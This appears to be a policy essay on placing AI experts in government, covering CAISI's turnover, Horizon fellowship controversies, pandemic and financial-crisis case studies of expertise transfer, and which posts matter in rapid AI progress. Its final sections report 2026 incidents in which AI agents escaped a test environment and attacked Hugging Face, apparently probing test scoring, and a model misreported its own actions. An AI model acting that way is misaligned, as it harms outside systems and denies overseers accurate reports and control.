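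Its directors did not last as well. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, which would mean he lost the post because of the same work that had qualified him for it. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

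MeriTalk reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the director of NIST took over temporarily. An official said Fall's appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The institute also lost some of its freedom to publish its findings. In June 2026, Senator Budd wrote to two of the president's senior advisers about reports that the institute had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that publication had stopped and that the institute's officials now also answered informally to a White House office. NIST's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. Some people thought closer ties to the White House might bring more money and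 attention. But if only the White House sees a worrying result, Congress cannot ask how the White House responded.

Money limits the staff too. Congress has given the institute $10 million a year for three years. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. NIST's job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* cites a "severe shortage of candidates". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that such experts can easily earn more in companies and that he wanted them to come for "tours of duty". A bill to make the institute permanent would double its budget to $20 million, and its sponsor thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

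Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press figures. It has advertised pay of up to £145,000 for technical staff. More than half of that maximum is an allowance on top of a normal civil service salary. The allowance helps the institute compete with companies without changing other officials' pay. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

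The British institute has therefore kept its experts and their standing, even after Leung stepped back. It has not yet faced a government that dislikes its work, and a minister who disliked it could start by cutting the allowance. Some conservatives in the United States want to protect the American institute from such a government. In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute published *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which called on Congress to give the American institute more money and guard its mission against political turnover.

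### Did placed experts change anything?

The best-documented case began before 2023. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague, under the 1970 law. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes released records of the arrangement and cites a news report that called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

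The evidence that Buchanan helped design the restrictions is fairly strong, but the evidence about what would have happened without him is much weaker. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales of chips to the Chinese company Huawei, and CSET had published research on chip controls that any official could read. Buchanan probably affected the details and timing more than the decision to act. Parts of the policy were also short-lived. In May 2025 the second Trump administration rescinded a later rule that had extended the controls to most of the world.

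Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, joined the White House through an ordinary appointment in April 2025. He became the main staff drafter of *America's AI Action Plan*. The administration published the plan in July, and Ball left in August. His influence on the wording is clearer than Buchanan's because drafting it was his job, but more senior officials decided what to approve. The plan gave the American institute new work, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited outside experts to help with it. Ball was able to shape an important text in four months because he arrived when the administration was about to write it.

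A former adviser who worked on AI in Trump's White House told Statecraft that visiting the relevant agencies in person had been enormously useful, and that formal rank seemed to matter less than one might expect. A new fellow can make such visits on her first day, although officials may give her less time than they would give someone from the White House.

Evidence that Horizon's fellows have influenced policy is weaker. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy the best chips before foreign customers could. Nobody has confirmed that the fellow helped with the bill, and Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked about this for its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Senate included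 the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out.

The article also mentions one fellow who supported export controls at a House committee and another who studied them at the agency that enforces them. Both got offers to stay in government, which shows that somebody there valued them but not that either changed a policy.

Some experts had influence without a government post. In October 2023 Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, told his staff that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. If his own account is accurate, a good outside report may have influenced policy as much as a fellow working in government, at least when officials already knew the person who sent it.

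### The charge of bought influence

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

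The arrangement can be a problem even if nobody gives these fellows orders. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe can fund both a programme that attracts people with the same fear and the experts those people consult. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023. A senator who doubts her fellow's advice may ask a think tank with the same funder for a second opinion, hear the same thing, and mistake one donor's outlook for agreement among experts.

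There is some evidence that outlook played a part in selection. Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview, so the document does not prove that candidates had to hold certain beliefs. But the stated interest may have affected who applied, since people read such documents before deciding whether to apply.

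The fellows can also take attention away from other problems. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote a White House document on rights and AI, told Politico that Congress might give AI only one burst of attention. In that case, a narrow set of advisers at that moment could do lasting harm even if everything they said was true.

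Another concern is the funders' financial interests. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large fundraising in 2021, and Raji argued that licences would protect the few companies able to meet the conditions. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have an interest. That would exclude Horizon's AI fellows from most of the work they came to do.

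At the 2027 rates, an ordinary fellow's pay and allowances come to as much as $153,000 a year. Thirty-five fellows would therefore cost up to about $5.4 million, which is more than half of what Congress gives the national institute for testing AI.

Republicans later made similar complaints. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would benefit it. Raji had worried that the network would distract government from regulating today's AI, whereas Cruz and Sacks worried that it would lead to too much regulation. They could all be right that a few donors had too much influence.

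### How Horizon and its funders reply

Horizon says that it takes no positions on policy, does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. The senators' staff told Politico that fellows work under senior aides and that the elected member makes the decisions. This is a good answer to the suggestion that fellows control policy, but a weaker one to the narrower charge that they influence it, because an aide who chooses which options a senator sees can affect the result without making the decision.

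Supporters also point out that Congress had used outside fellows for decades before Horizon existed, and that companies pay for some of them. In 2023 AAAS placed a small group of AI fellows in the Senate with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, which had far more direct interests in AI law than most foundations do. Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. But precedent shows only that Horizon is not unusual, and Stretton's rule would also cover the companies' fellows.

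Buchanan's case is weaker than it first looks because the released records show that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for his salary. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He also said that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the same law to hire AI experts.

The critics are partly wrong about disclosure. Open Philanthropy had already published the names and placements of the 2022 fellows when Fortune (2023) described the network's influence as covert, and Horizon's website lists its placements. But David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows, and a visitor to a Senate office would not learn that from a fellow's business card.

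The fellows' opinions seem to vary. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some are sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that shaped Open Philanthropy. Some have published essays against the more apocalyptic forecasts. That is encouraging, but a few essays don't show how common such views are. An outsider could survey each year's applicants and compare the opinions of those Horizon accepted with the opinions of those it rejected.

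The financial charge is harder to assess than either side suggests. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licences, so a fellow who promoted them would not have been carrying out that company's wishes. Altman supported licences. Open Philanthropy argued that strict rules would cost the largest companies most, but several experts disagreed. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He no longer stands to profit personally, but the charity may have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

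Horizon's current funders are also only partly known. When Politico asked how much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, Horizon's director did not answer. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Some 39 per cent came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and almost 60 per cent came through organisations such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation that mainly manage money for other donors. The filings do not name those donors, who might be Moskovitz's friends or people who disagree with him. Horizon could resolve this by asking their permission to publish a list.

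Both sides agree that Congress needs help. Cruz has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, and Horizon's director told Politico he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. If Congress paid for its own specialists, the objection to private money would largely disappear. Until then, an office that refuses a fellow may end up relying on lobbyists, who also have outside funding.

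### What changed after January 2025

Horizon already worked with both parties before Trump returned to office. The four senators in Politico's report were two Republicans and two Democrats. By November 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had taken fellows too.

Horizon has since built closer ties to the right. It runs a workshop on AI and security with the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative technology think tank. According to Harvard University (2026), which advertised the workshop to its students, many participants go on to other programmes, including the foundation's own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. People who expect a Republican administration to distrust Horizon can therefore start out through a programme that doesn't carry its name.

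Horizon has also begun to help people who do not need a placement. Its Career Accelerator, which started in April 2025, offers part-time mentoring and grants of up to $100,000. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, the second group has 45 people and the program aims to support 100 to 150 a year. Participants apply for jobs in the usual way, so the offices that hire them pay their salaries.

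Horizon's largest change is in whom it recruits. In July 2026 it sought experienced people for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in executive offices, to start as soon as possible. The pay is $170,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). By comparison, a member of Congress earns $174,000. Horizon prefers people who already have a security clearance, because several offices require one and getting it takes time. Recruiting experienced people suits a short timeline much better than training beginners does, but it favours people the government has already employed or vetted, who are less likely to bring it new views.

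The work with conservatives widens the range of parties more than the range of concerns, because Republicans and Democrats can both think the main danger is a catastrophe, or China. Raji complained that too few people in these offices worked on bias and privacy, and nine Republican placements do not address that shortage. Horizon could recruit more specialists in those subjects, as TechCongress already does for privacy.

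## Whether expertise carries over to a problem nobody has faced

An AI expert in a Senate office can improve a decision only if her knowledge applies to the problem that arises. In the invented example of the five conditions, this was true of half of the people in relevant posts. Nobody can check such a figure for an intelligence explosion, because none has happened. Pandemics and financial crises offer better evidence, because people spent years studying one disaster and then faced a different one.

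### Near and far transfer

Transfer is using knowledge or skill gained on one problem to solve a different one. A nurse who has learnt to draw blood from adults makes a near transfer when she draws it from teenagers. Using her experience of a busy ward to organise the evacuation of a flooded town would be a far transfer.

Psychologists have argued for a century about how often far transfer happens. Detterman (1993) claimed that it is rare. Others, according to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, think it is everywhere if one knows where to look.

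Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), argue that the two camps have been comparing different things. They describe transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what a person learnt and how she has to use it, for example, whether it was a fixed procedure or a general principle. The other six concern how far the new situation is from the old one in respects such as subject, place and time. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but say that nobody has tested the critical conditions for many important questions.

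A crisis adviser usually faces several of these differences at once. She may have read about one danger in a university library and have to apply what she learned to a different danger fifteen years later, among people who outrank her. Laboratory experiments on students are weak evidence of whether she will succeed.

The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who understand why a procedure works and can change it. For example, an adaptive cook who runs out of eggs can find a substitute because they know what the eggs do in the recipe. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people become adaptive by meeting varied problems and having time to ask why their methods work. On this view, adaptive experts should cope better with a one-off event, but they are hard to identify beforehand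 because both kinds perform equally well on familiar problems.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

Daniel Kahneman was best known for studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions in ordinary house fires, but not in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding.

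An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she meets the conditions for expertise. Kahneman and Klein note that many professionals are skilled at only part of their job and have trouble telling where that skill ends. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but bad at spotting fraud.

Nobody has experience of a one-off event as a whole, but parts of it can be familiar. No doctor had seen Covid-19 before the end of 2019, yet many had treated pneumonia, traced the contacts of infected people or calculated how fast an outbreak was growing. Their judgement deserved trust on those parts, but much less on how 330 million Americans would respond to a stay-at-home order.

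Forecasting is harder still. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years testing experts' long-range predictions of political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers, probably because history is too complex to predict. But people can learn to respond well to events they can't predict, as fire commanders do. Tetlock's results are therefore a strong argument against training people now to predict the politics of AI in 2040, but a much weaker one against training them to respond in 2040, when they could see what was happening.

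### American plans for an influenza pandemic

In 2005 governments feared that H5N1, a bird flu that had killed at least half of the people confirmed to have caught it, would begin to spread between people. A vaccine would take six months or more. President George W. Bush's White House asked a small team to work out what the country should do until one was ready.

Two of its members, Richard Hatchett and Carter Mecher, were doctors. Hatchett had directed biodefence policy at the White House, and from March 2006 he worked intensively on ways to slow a pandemic without drugs, according to *Pandemic Influenza* (2006), a workshop record from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Mecher came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. They proposed closing schools and telling people to stay home from work. Lipton and Steinhauer, in *The untold story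 of the birth of social distancing*, describe them reviewing the proposal at a burger restaurant, knowing that others would attack it.

The historical evidence seemed to be against them. Hatchett told Scientific American that the conventional wisdom was that such measures had failed in 1918, when influenza killed at least 500,000 Americans. A World Health Organization group had reviewed the record in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures*. Edmonton, Canada, for instance, had closed its schools, churches and theatres with no obvious effect on the epidemic. But the group noted that nobody seemed to have studied whether the measures had partly worked.

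The most eminent critic was D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Inglesby, Nuzzo and colleagues (2006), in *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza*, a paper he co-wrote, made several objections:

- People with influenza can infect others a day or two before they feel ill, so isolating the sick would miss many of them.
- Computer models could not predict behaviour. Children out of school might simply meet at the shopping mall.
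- Long closures would keep parents, including nurses, away from work. They would also deprive poor children of meals, at a time when 29.5 million children ate school lunches.
- Quarantine was enormously laborious. In 2003 Toronto had asked about 30,000 people to stay at home during an outbreak of SARS, a new coronavirus disease, with fewer than 500 cases.

They accepted closing schools for 10 to 14 days. They opposed longer closures unless other meeting places also closed, which they thought would almost certainly do serious harm.

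Hatchett and Mecher, with the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, compared records from 17 American cities in the autumn of 1918. CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007) reports that cities that acted early had peak weekly death rates about 50 per cent lower than those that acted late or not at all. Bootsma and Ferguson estimated in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007) that the most effective cities had cut transmission by up to 30–50 per cent.

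The reduction in total deaths was smaller, at 10 to 30 per cent in the most successful cities. Few cities kept their restrictions for more than six weeks, and many residents still had no immunity when the restrictions ended. Early closure was therefore most valuable if a vaccine was on the way, and there was none coming in 1918.

Critics had reason to doubt even these figures. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm pointed out that nobody knows whether people in 1918 did what officials told them to do. Hatchett answered that this mattered less than knowing that a city's actions could reduce transmission. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), the historian John Barry disputed how researchers had read the record for those two cities. Cities that the virus reached late also had more warning, so they may have differed from the others in more than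 their policies.

The CDC adopted the approach in February 2007, two months before the two studies appeared, in guidance that 14 federal agencies co-sponsored. A president choosing between the two camps by reputation would probably have picked Henderson's. Even with more trained experts, a leader still has to decide which of them to believe.

Events in 2020 supported some of the objections. Many American schools stayed shut for most of a year, and poorer children fell furthest behind. But people generally did not take their children to the mall. In March 2020, Thomas Inglesby, the first author of the 2006 paper, publicly urged Americans not to lift the restrictions too soon.

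### Mecher and Hatchett in 2020

On 28 January 2020 the United States had five confirmed cases of the new coronavirus. Mecher, by then a senior medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, warned a group of doctors and officials by email that the authorities were "behind the curve". Military.com's *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (2020) quotes him reminding them that they had made fun of him for wanting to close the schools, and saying that he now wanted to close the universities too.

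The group called its emails Red Dawn, after a film about Americans resisting an invasion. Several members had worked on the plans of the mid-2000s. ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save America* counted 25 federal officials who received the emails at various times. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, was one of them, but told ABC News he "didn't pay that much attention".

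The group's best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship in quarantine off Japan. In little more than two weeks the virus infected 691 passengers. Many had no symptoms, and some had barely left their cabins. On 25 February Mecher circulated a chart estimating that American deaths could reach 1.7 million, according to emails in American Oversight's *We Are Flying Blind*.

The CDC's own data suggested the opposite. Its director, Robert Redfield, told ABC News that his staff had traced about 850 contacts of the first dozen or so patients and found only two infections, both in spouses. Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked" for environments like this, in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. The agency was looking mainly at travellers from Wuhan and people they had met, so it could not detect the virus spreading among anyone else. Mecher had no better access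 to American cases than Redfield did, but he made better use of the evidence from a ship.

His warnings reached someone with authority. Robert Kadlec, who led preparedness at the health department, learnt from a Red Dawn email that a woman without symptoms had infected five relatives. According to The New York Times' *The 'Red Dawn' Emails* (2020), he and other officials decided the next day to recommend school closures and similar steps to President Trump. Before they could brief him, another official warned the public, the stock market fell and Trump was angry. The White House cancelled the meeting, and three weeks passed before Trump accepted the need for such measures. If infections doubled every four days, they would have grown about 38-fold in that time.

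Hatchett also received the Red Dawn emails, and he could direct money to vaccine research. Since 2017 he had run the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations support to develop vaccines against new diseases. On 23 January 2020, five days before Mecher's warning, CEPI (2020) announced that it would fund work on three vaccines by the companies Inovio and Moderna and the University of Queensland. Times Higher Education's *Queensland enlisted in search for coronavirus vaccine* (2020) noted that CEPI had already supported the university's effort to develop and test new vaccines in as little as 16 weeks.

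Hatchett did not have to know which of the three vaccines would succeed. Queensland abandoned its vaccine that December because it caused false positive results in HIV tests, and Inovio's never came into wide use. American regulators authorised Moderna's that same month, though CEPI can take only a little of the credit, since Moderna was already working with the US government, which soon spent far more on the vaccine.

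The two men had worked on the same plan, co-written the same study and recognised the same danger within days of each other. But Hatchett had a budget, while Mecher had to persuade a president. History is unlikely to offer a more controlled comparison of how much a person's post matters, although Hatchett's task was also easier, because paying for a vaccine that turns out to be unnecessary wastes some money, whereas closing a country's schools for nothing would be a scandal.

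### Britain, Taiwan and South Korea

Britain had planned for a pandemic for years and had plenty of experts, but the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, from July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong one. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. Officials assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so they planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths, and had little reason to build a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts. In February 2020 the public health agency could trace the contacts of about five new cases a week.

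British officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2016, so the relevant knowledge was available. The Inquiry blamed groupthink among advisers and ministers' failure to challenge them enough. A training programme that teaches every AI fellow the same scenario could encourage groupthink too.

Taiwan and South Korea had learnt from earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Taiwan's vice-president in 2020, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during the SARS outbreak of 2003. On 31 December 2019 Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Jeong Eun-kyeong, who ran South Korea's disease control agency, had helped manage the response to MERS in 2015, when a shortage of tests and secrecy about affected hospitals let the disease spread. In late January 2020 her agency asked companies to produce a test quickly, and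 regulators approved the first one about a week later.

They could do so partly because South Korea had changed its law after MERS to let regulators approve tests in an emergency. Taiwan had set up a permanent command centre after SARS, and the health minister who ran it in 2020 was a dentist. So the experts may deserve less credit than the laws and institutions they inherited and the public, which remembered the earlier outbreak and wore masks without much urging.

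Experience with a similar disease did not guarantee success against Covid-19. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, and officials there held lengthy inquiries into what had gone wrong, but Canada's Covid-19 death rate in 2020 was still more than twenty times South Korea's. Taiwan's officials were skilled at keeping the virus out but did not manage to end containment safely. They were slow to vaccinate the elderly, and over 10,000 people died when the Omicron variant arrived in 2022.

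### The preparedness rankings

In October 2019 a team from Johns Hopkins University, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. One of its leaders was Jennifer Nuzzo, who co-wrote the 2006 paper with Henderson. The table below compares some of the rankings with rounded official death counts.

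| Country | Rank in 2019 | Covid-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1,100 |
| Australia | 4 | 35 |
| Canada | 5 | 410 |
| Thailand | 6 | 1 |
| South Korea | 9 | 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 5 |
| Taiwan | Not ranked | 0.3 |

The two countries at the top did far worse than the others here. This comparison is partly unfair as a test of the index, because rich countries have older populations and count their dead more carefully. A later analysis, which Nuzzo also worked on, adjusted for age and uncounted deaths and found that better-prepared countries tended to lose fewer people, though the United States remained an exception.

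The team had assessed what each country had, such as laboratories, plans and trained epidemiologists, but it was less able to assess whether a particular president would use them. Anyone who measures a country's readiness for advanced AI by counting its experts would have the same difficulty.

### Wrong knowledge, the wrong post and no hearing

Britain failed mainly because its planners had the wrong knowledge. They held the right posts and ministers followed their advice, which made the error worse. Placing more experts of the same kind would not have helped, because Britain needed someone who would ask what to do if the next virus was not influenza.

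Mecher largely had the knowledge he needed, but he was in the wrong post to use it. He could analyse the data and write to well-connected people, but he could not close a school. Placement programmes exist to solve this problem.

Kadlec's case suggests that placement would not have been enough. He had a senior post and, by late February, the right advice, but he couldn't get it to the president in time. If Mecher had held Kadlec's job, he might have recommended closures a month earlier, when Trump would have had even less reason to agree.

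Sometimes it is hard to tell which failure occurred. In 2016 President Obama's staff wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks. It listed new coronaviruses among the dangers and gave officials questions to ask at each stage, including whether hospital staff had enough protective equipment. Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed the playbook. Administration officials replied that newer plans had replaced it. Elizabeth Neumann, then a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that the government had done many of the things in its plans, but too slowly. If she was right, following the playbook would have changed less than the staff who wrote it hoped, because officials also needed to know when to start.

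### Bernanke and the Great Depression

The economist Ben Bernanke is probably the best example of expertise carrying over to a new problem. He made his name with a 1983 paper on why the Depression of the 1930s was so deep. It argued that when banks failed, their knowledge of which borrowers were reliable was lost, so sound businesses could not get loans. In 2002 he apologised on behalf of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for letting this happen, and promised that it would not happen again. He became its chairman in 2006.

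In the 2008 crisis, few ordinary depositors queued outside banks as they had in the 1930s, because the government now insured their savings. Instead, large investors stopped lending to investment banks and withdrew from money market funds. Bernanke recognised this as a bank run in an unfamiliar form. The Federal Reserve lent to kinds of firms it had not supported since the Depression, and then bought bonds on an enormous scale. Unemployment peaked at 10 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933.

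This looks like adaptive expertise, since Bernanke could apply an explanation from one crisis to different institutions. But he was no better than others at forecasting. In March 2007 he told Congress that the trouble with risky mortgages was likely to be contained. That fits Tetlock's findings and suggests that an expert can misjudge whether a crisis is coming and still know how to respond to it.

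Some critics think Bernanke's study of history misled him. Anna Schwartz, who with Milton Friedman had written the classic account of the Federal Reserve's failures in the Depression, complained in October 2008 that he was fighting the last war. She thought lenders had enough cash but were afraid because they could not tell which firms were bankrupt. Others think he did too little. He and his colleagues left interest rates unchanged the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, which made the crisis much worse. The economist Laurence Ball has argued that the Federal Reserve could legally have saved Lehman, though Bernanke maintains that it could not.

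Another chairman might have done much the same. The Bank of England, whose governor was not known for work on the Depression, began buying bonds on a large scale within months. The 1930s also influenced 2008 through legislation. Deposit insurance, which Congress created in 1933, prevented the kind of panic that had destroyed thousands of banks.

Christina Romer, who had also studied the Depression, became President Obama's chief economist in January 2009. According to later press accounts, she calculated that filling the gap in the economy would take about $1.8 trillion of government spending and tax cuts, but the largest option in the memo that reached Obama was about half that. Congress passed $787 billion. Romer, like Mecher, had to persuade others, whereas Bernanke led an institution that could create money.

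### Facts, methods, contacts and habits

Specific facts carried over worst. Closing schools made good sense against influenza, which children spread efficiently, but less sense against Covid-19, which they did less to spread. British planners knew a lot about influenza, and that knowledge misled them. Facts helped when the new problem worked the same way as the old one, as with the bank runs Bernanke had studied, but nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

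Methods carried over better. Mecher had learnt to estimate how dangerous an epidemic was from limited early data, and his method worked on a virus he had never seen. South Korean officials knew how to get a test from a laboratory to a hospital. Neither skill required predicting the next disease correctly. Equivalent skills for AI might include testing an unfamiliar model or checking whether a country is keeping an agreement.

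Planners could quickly draw on their existing contacts in the new crisis, but those contacts gave them little influence. James Lawler, a doctor who had served in the Bush and Obama White Houses, began writing to fellow planners on New Year's Eve, after the first reports of unexplained pneumonia in China. A stranger with the same information would have needed weeks to reach them. Yet members of the network could pass a warning around the government for two months without anyone acting on it, and the network worked best where a member already had money or authority.

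Habits of judgement are the hardest to assess. Matthew Hepburn, an army doctor on the Red Dawn chain, advised treating the outbreak as the next pandemic and scaling back later if it faded. That was wise in 2020, but when a new swine flu appeared in spring 2009, the CDC advised schools with cases to close and withdrew the advice within days because the disease was proving mild. After a catastrophe, journalists tend to interview people who predicted it, and those include anyone who always expects the worst. To tell good judgement from habitual alarm, someone would have to record an expert's warnings as she makes them, including those about outbreaks that never became serious.

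Exercises can provide some of the practice that rare events do not, but only if the organisers vary them. A British official who had rehearsed influenza several times would have become better at carrying out the wrong plan. Kahneman and Klein recommend a remedy that Klein devised, the premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, and each takes two minutes to write down why. A single British planner could have exposed the mistake by writing that the virus wasn't influenza.

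## Which posts will decide matters during rapid AI progress

In early 2020, Hatchett's post let him pay for coronavirus vaccines, while Mecher could only send emails. Anyone placing AI experts today has to guess which posts will have power during an intelligence explosion. The events of 2026 offer some evidence, because companies, evaluators, politicians and prosecutors all had to respond when AI systems escaped from tests.

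### What each post can do

The chief executive of an AI company can stop a training run or cancel a release within hours. A board can dismiss the chief executive, although OpenAI's staff undid such a dismissal in 2023. A company's safety lead usually has no veto, but chooses the tests, explains the results and recommends what to do.

The staff who write the rules for a model's behaviour get less attention. Developers train the model to follow these rules, so one sentence in them can affect millions of conversations. The philosopher Amanda Askell led the writing of Anthropic's rules for Claude. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on power-seeking AI in 2021, also worked on them.

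A head of state can restrict exports, command the armed forces and negotiate with rival countries. Security advisers lack that authority, but they influence which warnings the leader hears. Regulators can fine a company or block a product if the law allows it. Outside evaluators can examine what a company shows them and publish what they find. Legislators can pass binding laws and force witnesses to testify. Courts can order a company to change its conduct, but only after somebody sues.

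### Who paused training and shelved a model

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks that use external tools (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

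Rai does not say who made the final decision. Altman most likely made or approved it, based on evidence from Jain's staff. Jain had researched the reliability of machine learning at MIT, so in this case an expert advised and an executive without that background probably decided. Her staff's expertise mattered because it let them turn a general worry into a test, which the model failed. A chief executive can easily overrule a colleague who has a bad feeling about a model, but would find it harder to ignore records of the model misreporting its own actions.

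Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. Although Amodei had studied AI accidents for a decade and Altman had not, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused after discovering that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins therefore probably did more to cause the pauses than either leader's expertise did. Expertise at the top might matter more before an accident, when a company has to decide whether to take a risk.

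### What the evaluators could see

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Early safety research had prepared people for this job, since METR began as Christiano's testing team. But they could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access.

Anthropic then pledged to give independent evaluators the access that its employees have. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced its terms on 16 November, and many safety researchers thought they fell far short of his promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

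OpenAI chose four organisations. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Steinhardt's nonprofit, Transluce, agreed to a six-week pilot (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

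The restrictions on talking to staff may matter most. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Nobody from the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals limit its conclusions.

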